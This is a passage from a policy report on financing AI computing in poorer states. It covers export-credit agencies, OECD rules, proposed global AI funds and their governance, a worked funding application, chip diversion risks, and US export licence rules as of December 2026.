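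EXIM's legal authority also expires on 31 December 2026. According to *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Congress had still not decided at the start of the month whether to extend it or close the bank. During earlier lapses, EXIM approved no new deals, and its business took years to recover.

### China, the Gulf and Europe

China's two main export-credit agencies are the Export-Import Bank of China, which mostly lends to foreign buyers, and Sinosure, which insures loans and exports. Their combined export credit peaked at about $39 billion in 2018. Since then, state-owned companies and banks have paid for more overseas projects themselves, especially in high technology. A poorer state might therefore get its Chinese financing from the company that sells the equipment.

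The known Chinese-financed projects are ordinary government data centres, not large AI systems. In 2019 Huawei agreed to build a data centre and provide related services at Konza, a planned technology city in Kenya, for about $175 million with concessional Chinese finance. In 2021 Senegal opened a government data centre equipped by Huawei and paid for with a Chinese loan. China may also have financed AI chips in deals that are not publicly known, since its Export-Import Bank puts confidentiality clauses in its loans to governments.

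The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion programme for AI projects in Africa in November 2025 and gave a leading role to the Abu Dhabi Exports Office, its export-finance agency. The programme targets poorer states more directly than ExportSI does. But the Emirates do not make leading AI chips, so any project that uses American ones would still need the US government's permission.

Italy and France both provide far more export credit than the United States, but neither has a prominent programme for AI computing in poorer states. Their export credit grew in 2025 mainly because of cruise ships and a nuclear project. Some European agencies offer a "shopping line", a single loan for many purchases from a few suppliers, which could suit AI computing. A ministry could use one to replace its servers in stages without negotiating a new loan each time.

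### The OECD Arrangement

In 1978 the main exporting countries agreed to limit the credit terms they could offer, so that their agencies would not keep undercutting each other at taxpayers' expense. The Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, as it is now called, is a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty. Its members are the European Union, the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. China, India and the Gulf states are not members.

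The minimum price of a loan starts from the interest rate on government bonds in the same currency. The lender adds a risk premium that depends on details such as the length of the loan and on the borrower's country, which the OECD scores from 0 (safest) to 7 (riskiest). In an invented example, a borrower in a safe country might pay 5 percent while one in a risky country pays 7 percent. The buyer must normally pay at least 15 percent of the contract up front.

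Since 2023 the Arrangement has allowed most loans to run for up to 15 years, and those for some climate projects for up to 22. These limits do little to protect a buyer of short-lived equipment. If a state paid $15 million up front for a $100 million system and repaid the other $85 million in equal parts over 15 years, it would still owe $56.7 million when the machines reached the end of their five-year life. The Arrangement's special rules for ships, aircraft and nuclear plants do not cover chips.

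Tied aid, which the recipient must spend in the donor's country, has stricter rules. Members may not offer it to upper-middle-income or high-income countries, or for projects that could pay for themselves. At least 35 percent of its value must be a gift, or 50 percent for the least developed countries. The minimum is set high to make tied aid too expensive for a government to use just to win an ordinary sale.

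A health ministry's computing system would probably qualify because it earns no revenue, while a commercial cloud company's would not. A donor could meet the 35 percent rule with a $35 million grant and a $65 million loan at normal export-credit rates. The 40 percent subsidy described earlier would also pass, except in a least developed country.

### What tying adds to the price

A supplier that knows the buyer cannot go elsewhere can charge more. Catrinus Jepma's *The Tying of Aid* (1991) put the extra cost at 15 to 30 percent, still the standard estimate. The table applies that range to the $100 million system when the donor pays 35 percent of the price.

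| $ million | Open bidding | Tied, price 15% higher | Tied, price 30% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 115 | 130 |
| Donor's grant | 35 | 40.3 | 45.5 |
| State pays | 65 | 74.8 | 84.5 |
| State's saving compared with $100 million | 35 | 25.3 | 15.5 |

In the last column, the donor spends $10.5 million more than under open bidding, and the state saves $19.5 million less. The combined $30 million goes to the supplier's higher price or the cost of its less efficient production.

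Tying can do more harm when the state gets a loan instead of a grant. Borrowing $100 million for five years at 7 percent instead of 12 saves the state $16.8 million in interest. If the tied supplier charged 14 percent more, the saving would disappear. An ordinary export credit can therefore be a worse deal than a bank loan that charges more interest but can be spent anywhere.

Jepma's estimate is old and covers aid in general, so it may not fit AI chips. Nvidia sells worldwide, and a buyer who wants its chips loses little from being required to buy American ones. The extra cost is more likely to come from servers, installation, cloud services and software, where that requirement excludes more competitors. With a Chinese loan, the drawback may instead be lower performance, because Chinese chips have so far been less powerful than Nvidia's best.

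Poorer states also cannot count on tied aid. Arrangement members gave about $5.9 billion of it in 2025, over 40 percent less than the year before, and only $480 million went to the least developed countries. The United States does not start tied-aid offers through EXIM, and its other agencies cut theirs by about 90 percent. Untied aid lets the recipient buy from whichever country makes the best offer. Members reported $12 billion of it under the Arrangement's transparency rules, of which India received $3.8 billion.

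### Better offers or weaker safeguards

Angola is the best evidence that rivalry helps poorer states. It has borrowed an estimated $28 billion from China since 2002, more than any other African country. EXIM then approved three deals there under the programme Congress created to compete with China: a $900 million loan for solar power in 2023, a $1.6 billion loan for solar power and water in 2024, and a $363 million guarantee for bridges. A government that wants a data centre could similarly ask Washington, Beijing and Abu Dhabi for offers and use each offer to negotiate better terms from the others.

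Few states can expect as much attention as Angola, which has oil and a useful Atlantic port. A small landlocked country may get one offer or none. Matray and colleagues found that every country with Chinese export credit also had some from the West, but those that took a large share of one side's lending rarely took a large share of the other's.

The main argument against rivalry is that suppliers compete by dropping conditions as well as by cutting prices. A state that found safeguards burdensome could accept the offer with the fewest. The Arrangement's record suggests this danger is real. When the OECD gave a country a worse risk score, members of the Arrangement lent it less, as the rules intend, but lenders outside the Arrangement did not cut back, and neither did members when the borrower was a close political ally. If governments relax a rule about interest rates for their friends,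 they may also relax a rule about chips.

This test concerns financial risk, and governments might take a shared danger from AI more seriously. But it covers decades of real lending, whereas nobody has yet tried to enforce AI safeguards through export credit. Price competition is probably good for the states that can attract it, so an agreement doesn't need to prevent it, but it does need to keep suppliers from competing by weakening safeguards.

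### Coordinating national programmes

The simplest approach would be for every export-credit agency in the agreement to refuse to finance an AI system above a certain size unless an independent body had certified the buyer's safeguards. The agencies could otherwise keep their own budgets, suppliers and terms. Independent certification would make it harder for a lender to excuse an ally. China would be easier to persuade because it could accept this condition without joining the Arrangement or following its rules on interest rates.

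The Arrangement already has procedures that negotiators could adapt:

- **Prior notice.** Members must tell each other about tied aid before bidding closes, so that rivals can object or match the offer. A notice for an AI system could give the buyer, the site, the number of chips and the date of the safeguards certificate.
- **Common lines.** Members can agree by consensus to depart from the normal rules. They did this for Ukraine, whose income was too high for tied aid, and so allowed $430 million of it in 2025. A common line could let certified states pay a lower risk premium or a smaller deposit.
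- **Co-financing.** One agency deals with the buyer, and agencies in other supplier countries reinsure their share. If the United States supplied $60 million of the system and South Korea $40 million, the Korean agency would bear 40 percent of any loss. The buyer would sign one contract and could have one set of safeguards.

EXIM has co-financing agreements with 20 agencies, but almost all the deals it made under them in 2025 were for aircraft. The same agreements would also suit computing systems, because these often combine parts from several countries.

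Lenders would still need someone else to watch how a state uses the machines. GAO's *Export-Import Bank* (2026) reports that by August EXIM was not monitoring the use of any export with both military and civilian purposes, because buyers had repaid all the loans for such exports. Chips can remain useful after a five-year loan ends, so monitoring under an AI agreement should last as long as the state has the chips.

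Coordination would give the agreement influence over far more money than it could raise itself. Official agencies provided about $123 billion of medium- and long-term export credit in 2025, while the ozone treaty's fund approved $4.38 billion in its first 35 years. But national agencies would still choose their own customers, and a shared condition on safeguards would not help a state that no supplier wanted to finance. Indonesia, Morocco and Ukraine received 70 percent of all tied aid in 2025.

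## A common fund and how it would handle an application

National export-credit agencies lend where their own exporters want to sell, so some poorer states get no offer. A common fund could choose applicants by need and combine grants, guarantees and insurance in a single decision. Governments and international bodies have made several proposals to pool money, but most of the sums are still targets or announcements.

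### The proposals in December 2026

The most detailed proposal is the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which suggests a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. UN members asked for the proposal in September 2024, when they adopted a non-binding agreement called the Global Digital Compact, and Secretary-General António Guterres responded with it in July 2025.

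Guterres's report sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have weak power and internet connections, few specialists and usually no AI strategy, while tier 4 countries train their own large models. The fund would give tier 0 countries a minimum of computing, data, skills and models, and move a first group into tier 1 within two to four years. The UN counts 92 members as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If they shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million, a third of the price of the $100 million example system. For tiers 0 and 1, the report recommends a small amount of local computing topped up with rented machines.

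The fund does not exist yet. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he called less than 1 percent of a single technology company's yearly revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Global Issues, *AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'*, 2026). It was still only a proposal on 23 November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, which tracks the Compact's promises, lists the first milestone as completed, but that milestone was only the delivery of the 2025 report.

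The November news came from a summit in Barbados, where participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with common testing, independent oversight and support for countries that need help to apply the rules. Few proposals in current diplomacy come closer to exchanging help for safeguards. But the support would pay for safety measures, much as the ozone fund pays for compliance, and might not buy any computing.

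The largest sum is the $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which leaders at a summit in Kigali resolved to set up in April 2025. That is twenty times the UN's target. The United Nations report lists the fund among recent announcements and warns that several of them named no clear source of money. It adds that even if the fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

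Current AI is smaller but has named backers. Velasco and colleagues report that governments, foundations and technology companies launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025 with an initial $400 million. It supports datasets, open-source tools and infrastructure that anyone can use, so a state could benefit without receiving its own machines. Anne Bouverot's "1% AI" idea, also French, has not led to a fund.

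China's World AI Cooperation Organization now has 38 founding members. China's legislature approved the founding agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026), making China the first member to do so (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes the organisation's aims and legal status but mentions no fund or budget. President Xi separately promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

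| Proposal | Sum announced | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion | None, since the fund does not exist |
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | No clear source; no known payments |
| Current AI | $400 million | Pledged at launch; amount paid unclear |
| "1% AI" | None | None |
| World Bank Group's combined loans, investments and guarantees | No separate fund | The group's ordinary resources |
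| World AI Cooperation Organization | None | Training places promised by China |

The World Bank's approach is the most practical of these, because the bank already has money and staff and needs no new treaty. But it relies mainly on loans and guarantees, so it is least suited to the poorest applicants.

A pledge cannot fund an applicant until the donor has signed a contract, found the money in its budget and transferred it. A common fund should publish how much money has reached each of these stages and commit only what it has received, as the Multilateral Fund did at its founding.

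### Lessons from nine funds

Velasco and colleagues, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, looked to older funds for guidance on how to design one for AI. They first reviewed research on health, climate, infrastructure and technology funding for features that seemed to help or to cause trouble. They then compared nine funds:

- Health: Gavi; the Global Financing Facility, which works on the health of women and children; and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria
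- Climate and environment: the Adaptation Fund; the Global Environment Facility; the Green Climate Fund; and South Africa's Just Transition Transaction, which helps the country move away from coal
- Infrastructure and technology: the Global Infrastructure Facility and the UN Technology Bank

The funds were deliberately chosen to be very different, on the reasoning that a feature that helps with both vaccines and forests is more likely to help with AI.

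The comparison produced five design principles:

1. Many parties share authority. No contributor has more than 20 percent of the votes, and independent experts review each proposal.
2. Recipients set the priorities, in an investment plan that their own government endorses.
3. Money is predictable. Donors commit it for three to five years at a time, and the fund keeps a reserve equal to a year's payments.
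4. A few clear indicators measure results, and the fund revises them as evidence comes in.
5. Random audits, protection for whistleblowers and prompt publication of contracts guard against fraud.

If contributors held all the votes, a fund would need at least five of them to meet the 20 percent limit. The draft treaty on superintelligence starts with two paying members, so it could not meet the limit. A fund that gave recipients half the votes, as the ozone fund does, could meet it with three donors, each holding just under 17 percent of the votes.

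The paper also suggests a 25 percent vendor cap for computing. It does not define the cap, but presumably no company should get more than a quarter of the fund's spending on computing. The fund could apply this to companies that rent out or assemble complete systems, since there are many of them, but there are too few chip makers for the cap to be practical for them.

Velasco and colleagues call their findings hypotheses that nobody has tested for AI. All nine funds they compared attracted substantial contributions or pledges, so the comparison cannot explain why some proposed funds never start, which is the main danger for the Global Fund for AI. The paper's ratings also complicate its first principle. Velasco and colleagues praise Gavi and the Global Environment Facility in the main text for sharing authority, but fault both in an annex for donor influence. Sharing board seats evidently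 does not stop the largest contributors from getting their way by other means.

### What voting rules prevent

Gavi's board has 28 members, including representatives of donor and recipient governments, international agencies, foundations, vaccine makers, research institutes and civil society, as well as independent members. The board tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, needs a two-thirds majority, so no group can pass a decision alone. An Independent Review Committee must approve each grant before the board can, which makes it harder for a board member to push through a weak application from an ally.

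Velasco and colleagues argue that drug companies on Gavi's board helped to keep vaccine prices secret. To reduce the risk of similar secrecy, an AI fund could consult chip makers and cloud companies without giving them a vote on what it buys.

The Global Environment Facility pays for environmental projects in developing countries. If its members cannot agree, a decision needs the support of 60 percent of member countries and of members that provided 60 percent of the money. If three donors provided 65 percent of the money in a hypothetical fund with 100 members, they would pass the second test but need 57 other countries to pass the first. Eighty recipients would pass the first test but fail the second if the three donors opposed them.

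The double test still lets a donor that provides more than 40 percent of the money block any decision alone. If each donor's share were limited to 20 percent, at least three donors would have to agree to block one.

The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, gives each of its 16 board members one vote, regardless of how much their country contributes. Most seats go to regional groups, with one reserved for the least developed countries and one for small island states. Developing countries have a majority, so donors cannot gain control by giving more. National institutions that pass an expert check can also receive money directly, rather than through a UN agency or development bank. Donors who dislike this arrangement can give less, which matters more now than when the fund had its own income.

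### Who would pay

Under **assessed dues**, the agreement would fix each member's share. Replacing one $100 million system in each of 70 states every five years would cost $1.4 billion a year. On the UN's scale for its regular budget, the United States would pay 22 percent, or $308 million, and China about 20 percent, or $280 million. No least developed country would pay more than 0.01 percent, or $140,000.

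Dues would be the fairest and most predictable source of money, but they need the consent of the largest payers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A government with that view is unlikely to agree to yearly dues. Without the United States, each of the other members would have to pay 28 percent more to raise the same total.

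**Voluntary pledges.** Guterres proposes only voluntary sources, which can start sooner because no treaty has to fix the shares. The fund could borrow against pledges to get the money earlier. Donors to Gavi have signed legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank has turned these into bonds. According to the United Nations report, the bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years it used them. If a donor promised an AI fund $10 million a year for 15 years and investors accepted 4 percent interest, the fund could raise about $111 million at once, enough for one system. The donor would still be paying long after the machines had gone out of use, but the poorer state would owe nothing.

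Guterres also suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions, and he expects these rates to raise substantial sums. But raising $3 billion at the higher rate would take $6 trillion of transactions, roughly the value of the world's online retail sales in a year. At the lower rate it would take $30 trillion. His report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. That is a useful precedent for small charges, but governments required passengers to pay it, whereas the platforms' donations would be voluntary.

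Creditor governments could also cancel debts if the debtor spent an equal amount on AI. The offer is worth less to a debtor that would not have repaid in full. A state that expected to repay only $50 million of a $100 million debt would lose by spending $100 million on AI to have the debt cancelled.

**A levy on AI companies or chips** could finance the fund. Chip sales would be easier to levy because a few companies make most of them. If these sales came to $300 billion a year (a round figure for illustration), a levy of half a percent would raise $1.5 billion, just enough to cover the 70 systems.

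The formula for dividing a subsidy between buyers and sellers also applies to a tax. With the elasticities assumed earlier for a shortage, a 1 percent levy on a $30,000 chip would cost the buyer about $50 and the seller about $250. Once factories could expand, the buyer would pay $240 of the $300. Poorer states should therefore be exempt, because otherwise they would help pay for their own grants.

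The Adaptation Fund was first financed in a similar way. It received 2 percent of the carbon credits issued under a UN scheme, so donors didn't have to approve its money each year. Then the carbon market collapsed, and the fund came to depend on pledges. Income from chips could also fall sharply if the AI boom ended, so the common fund would need to save in good years. An American levy would probably have to apply to domestic sales or company profits, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Congress would then have to send money raised at home to an international fund.

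A mix of funding sources is more realistic than any single one. Dues could cover staff and inspections, which must continue every year, while pledges and any levy could pay for computing.

### An application for $100 million

Suppose a fund exists under a multilateral AI agreement, and the lower-middle-income state in the $100 million example applies to it. The table lists the steps. No existing fund follows all of them.

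| Step | Who acts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National plan | The state | Velasco and colleagues |
| 2. Expert review | Independent panel, then the board | Velasco and colleagues |
| 3. Safeguards check | Separate inspection body | Inferred from Belfield's proposal and the uranium fuel bank |
| 4. Export licence | Supplier's government | Inferred from current American practice |
| 5. Choice of instrument | The fund | Matching finance to a country's stage comes from the United Nations; the tests are inferred |
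| 6. Competitive purchase | The state, with the fund checking | Velasco and colleagues |
| 7. Payment in instalments | The fund | Velasco and colleagues; buying in two stages is inferred |
| 8. Metering of use | The data centre's operator | Velasco and colleagues; job records inferred from Shanghai's vouchers |
| 9. Review after a year | The fund | Velasco and colleagues |
| 10. Suspension | Inspection body and fund | Inferred |
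| 11. Appeal | Independent panel | Inferred |

#### From plan to licence

The national plan covers data and models as well as machines, with a budget and indicators for each. Requiring this plan could exclude the states that most need help, since 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, according to the United Nations report. The fund could offer these countries a small grant to write one. The plan should state how much computing the state needs and who will use it, but leave the price open, because a quotation would be out of date by the end of the review.

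Independent experts then check whether the plan is technically sound and whether a supplier has shaped it to suit its own products. In this case, they find that the health and education ministries have firm plans to use a third of the machines, while the estimate of demand for the rest is a guess.

Meanwhile, the inspection body checks the site's security, the chip registry and the state's record under the agreement. In the invented figures from the discussion of incremental cost, secure premises and staff would cost $8 million over five years. The fund would pay all of this, on top of its help with the $100 million, because the agreement creates the expense.

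Before it licenses an export, the supplier's government wants to know who is selling what to whom, but the state has not yet chosen a seller. That government could first approve a number of chips for a named site, then issue the final licence after the purchase competition. The fund would release no money for chips until it had the final licence, so the state would not owe interest on machines that it could not import.

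#### Matching the instrument to the obstacle

The fund next has to find out what obstacle the state faces, because a grant would waste scarce money if the state could afford to borrow, and a guarantee would only add to the state's debts if it couldn't.

| Obstacle | Suitable instrument | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The service earns no revenue and the budget cannot cover it | Grant | Could the state repay even at a low interest rate? |
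| The state can repay, but lenders overestimate the risk | Guarantee | Does the bank charge much more than the expected loss? |
| One rare event deters every lender | Insurance or a shared reserve | Would banks lend if someone else covered that event? |
| Demand is small or uncertain | Computing voucher | Would renting cost less at the expected level of use? |

To apply the test for a guarantee, the fund has to estimate the true risk of default. The bank in the example charges 12 percent, 7 points more than the 5 percent assumed for a safe borrower. With the earlier 4 percent yearly chance of default, the expected loss accounts for only 3.2 of those points, and a guarantee could reduce the other 3.8. If the chance of default were really 8 percent a year, the expected loss would be 6.4 points and the bank's rate would be close to fair. A cheap guarantee would then be a hidden subsidy, and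 the fund should record it as one.

In this case, the fund gives a grant for 40 percent of the price, because clinics and schools will not pay for the service. It guarantees half of a $60 million bank loan for the rest, and the bank lowers its rate to 8.5 percent. With a guarantee fee of 0.75 percent a year, the state pays about $76.9 million in total. It would pay $83.2 million with the grant alone and $138.7 million with no help. The state also joins the shared reserve of computing, in case its supplier cuts it off.

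This mixture would be wrong for a tier 0 country. Guterres reports that such countries find it extremely difficult to get private loans, so there would be few loans to guarantee. A voucher and a training grant would be a better start.

#### Buying in two stages

The state invites bids and publishes the contract within 72 hours of signing it, the deadline that Velasco and colleagues suggest. Bidders quote for five years of service, including repairs and electricity, because the machine that is cheapest to buy may be expensive to run.

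Velasco and colleagues would release a first instalment for twelve months and a second after a review. This schedule works better for salaries and rented computing than for buying machines, because a seller expects full payment on delivery, which leaves the fund with nothing to withhold. The state can solve this by buying in two stages. It first spends $40 million on the building, power and cooling, and $20 million on servers with 500 chips. A year later, it spends the remaining $40 million on more servers. The grant covers 40 percent of each stage.

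Waiting also means the same money buys more computing. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, the second $40 million will buy as much as $59.6 million would have bought at the start. The state loses a year's use of the later machines, but this matters little if it would not have had enough work for them.

Meters show how much of the available computing is used. The first 500 chips can supply 4.4 million chip-hours in a year. If users take only a fifth of that, as may have happened in India's subsidised pool, the reviewers should delay the second purchase and find out why. If the ministry has enough machines but too few engineers, the fund could move part of the money to training. A simple target for use would be a mistake, because an operator could meet it by running pointless jobs. Records of each job, like those that Shanghai requires, make this harder.

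#### Suspension and appeal

The response to a problem should depend on its seriousness. A late report would lead to a new deadline, and low use would delay the second instalment. Evidence of a forbidden training run would immediately stop all payments and any rented computing, but the bank loan and the fund's guarantee to the bank would continue.

The state also needs a way to stop using a model. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that buyers of AI should be able to cut off a model in an emergency and that this had to be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports. The purchase contract could give the state that right and suspend its usage targets while the state investigates.

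The fund's board is poorly suited to judging appeals because a large donor could block a vote and leave the default outcome in place. Under the Global Environment Facility's double test, a donor that provides 41 percent of the money could do this alone. If a suspension lasts until the board votes to lift it, that donor could keep a rival suspended indefinitely. If it instead ends unless the board votes to extend it, the donor could protect an ally that has broken the rules.

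A panel of three could decide instead. The state and the inspection body would each choose one member, and those two would choose the third. The panel would have sixty days to rule. If it missed the deadline in a dispute over reporting or use, payments would resume. If the dispute concerned a suspected forbidden training run, the machines would stay off except for essential services, and the fund would cover the state's loan payments until the panel ruled.

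## Diversion, misuse and states that leave the agreement

An appeals panel's order to keep a state's machines off can be enforced only if someone is able to switch them off and they are still where the fund sent them. Subsidised computing carries four separate dangers: chips can reach unapproved users, approved users can do dangerous work, thieves can take machines or model files from badly defended sites, and a government can leave the agreement and keep what it has. A safeguard against one danger may do little about the others.

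### Chips that reach unapproved users

Diversion is the transfer of chips, or access to them, to an unapproved user or purpose. The largest known cases involve American chips going to China. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

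Prosecutors expanded a bigger case on 8 December with new charges, announced in the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). One defendant is a Chinese electronics executive who allegedly worked on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, values the servers at $2.5 billion, the price of 25 systems like the one in the $100 million example. These accusations have not been proven in court, and they concern private companies.

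Court cases cover only what investigators have found. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is patchy. A programme that paid for 70 systems of 2,000 chips each would also have paid for 140,000 chips, so losing all of them would add about one year's smuggling at the middle estimate for 2024.

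A subsidy makes diversion more profitable. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and an unapproved buyer would pay $36,000 (an invented figure). An owner who paid full price would gain $6,000 by reselling it, while an owner with a 40 percent subsidy would have paid $18,000 and would gain $18,000. Someone with a 40 percent voucher could also rent an H100 for $1.64 an hour and sublet it at the market rate of $2.74.

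A fund can watch its customers more closely than an ordinary seller can, because they have declared a site and registered their chips, and they usually want more money later. A subsidised programme with these checks would probably lose a smaller share of its chips than ordinary trade does, while one without them would probably lose a larger share.

### Dangerous work and stolen models

Some dangerous work needs very little computing. Adapting a small open model, for example, takes a few hours on one chip, which anyone can rent for about $10. A subsidy therefore adds little to this danger, and a limit on cluster size does not reduce it.

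The subsidy matters more for large training runs. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft treaty on superintelligence would ban training, costs about $1.9 million at the H100 rental price. A 40 percent voucher would cut that to $1.1 million. The operator would almost certainly notice such a run, because it would occupy 2,000 chips for two weeks, but might not be able to tell from its records what the model was for.

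The risk of theft depends more on which models a site holds than on how many chips it has. Anyone can download an open model, so nobody needs to steal one. A closed model is at risk once a company installs it on local servers, because its weights fit on a few disks. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) concluded that even leading developers could not yet defend their models against the most capable states. A health ministry is unlikely to do better. An unsubsidised buyer with $100 million can usually afford guards and security engineers as well, but a subsidised buyer may not be able to unless the fund pays for them.

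American export rules no longer address this danger directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the US government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule removed the requirement. A multilateral AI agreement could address the danger by keeping closed models off recipients' servers and offering them over the internet.

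### What a departing state keeps

O'Keefe's warning that a state could collect chips and then break its promises applies mainly to machines on its own territory. Suppose the state in the $100 million example, which received a 40 percent subsidy and borrowed the rest at 12 percent, leaves the agreement after two years.

| | Bought | Leased, installed at home | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines the state holds | All | All, if it refuses to return them | None |
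| Cost of equal new hardware | $45.0 million | $45.0 million | None to replace |
| Payments still due | $40.0 million | The rest of the lease | Little or nothing |
| Models and data | All | All | Whatever it has copied |

If the state keeps repaying its loan, its machines are worth about $5 million more than its debt. If it also defaults, it keeps $45 million of hardware and repays nothing. The donor cannot recover its $40 million subsidy, and a fund that guaranteed half the loan could owe the bank another $20 million. If the state had bought the same machines from an ordinary seller, it would still have them, but no donor would have helped to pay for them.

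A lease gives the supplier a legal claim to the machines, but a hostile government can ignore it. In 2022, after sanctions forced foreign owners to end their leases, Russia kept more than 400 airliners. American nuclear agreements generally give the United States the right to demand equipment back if the partner ends international inspections. A computing contract could include the same right, but to enforce it the supplier would still need the state's cooperation or some way to disable the machines.

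The chips' resale value falls quickly. At the 9 percent failure rate cited earlier, three-quarters of the chips would still work without repairs three years after the departure. New hardware of equal performance would then cost about $10 million.

The chips' usefulness for training falls much more slowly, because software improves. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, which is a 23-fold reduction over three years. Even with a quarter of its chips broken, the state could then train a model that would have needed 17 times its full original capacity on the day it left.

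A donor that fears being overtaken can therefore take reassurance from ageing hardware, since those with newer chips will be much further ahead, but a donor that thinks AI is dangerous in anyone's hands above some fixed level of ability has little reason to be reassured.

### Export licences in December 2026

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product abroad. The main rules for advanced AI chips are American. The latest, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally ended the 2025 plan for worldwide licensing and added narrower controls.

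The rule that applies to a poorer state depends largely on whether the state is in country group D, a list of countries of concern in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The list includes Pakistan, Egypt and arms-embargoed states such as Somalia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where Raxio planned one of its data centres. It does not include Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, Bangladesh or India.

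| Transaction involving advanced American chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A ministry in Kenya or Bangladesh buys them for its own use | Generally no |
| A ministry in Pakistan, Egypt or the Democratic Republic of Congo buys them | Yes |
| A Chinese-owned company buys them for a data centre in Kenya | Yes |
| A Kenyan data centre will rent a large amount of computing to Chinese companies | Yes |
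| Several poorer states share a new data centre in Malaysia | Yes, unless an American company receives the chips and the seller reports the sale |

The rule on Chinese-owned buyers dates from 2023. BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) that it still applies wherever the buyer is located. The rule could complicate projects in which a Chinese contractor supplies American hardware.

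The control on renting is new. BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Now a licence is needed when a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China, Macau or an arms-embargoed state. An H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. The threshold applies to the combined total for linked data centres, and the rule also covers operators that take on such customers later.

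This also affects regional sharing among poorer states. A Kenyan facility could rent 285 H100s to companies from the Democratic Republic of Congo without reaching the licensing threshold, and that many chips would meet Gitau's estimate of Africa's current needs. Renting those companies a full 2,000-chip system would require a licence.

BIS added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. None of them is a poorer state, but some are natural places to host machines for poorer neighbours. BIS also threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion, so a whole country could lose easy access because its government failed to control one dishonest company.

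These rules may change again soon. The public can comment on them until 19 January 2027, and Congress is considering further controls.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Most useful against | Main weakness | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting instead of shipping | Resale, departure | The supplier can cut access | In commercial use |
| Hosting in a third country | Departure | The host can change its rules | In commercial use; data embassies exist for storage |
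| Chip registry | Resale | Entries need checking | International registry only proposed |
| Location checks | Resale | They show where a chip is, not its use | Legal requirement only proposed |
| Inspection | Resale, large training runs | Expensive, and weak if announced | Some national export checks; AI treaty inspections only proposed |
| Payment in stages | Resale, breaches by the state | Stops working after the last payment | Common in aid; proposed for AI funds |
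| Limits on cluster size | Large training runs | Must tighten as software improves | US licence threshold in force; treaty limits only proposed |

Location checks are the closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to show whether someone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version from March that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. As of 8 December, the House's defence bill included the act and Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

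The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement for location checks "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia had not confirmed his account.

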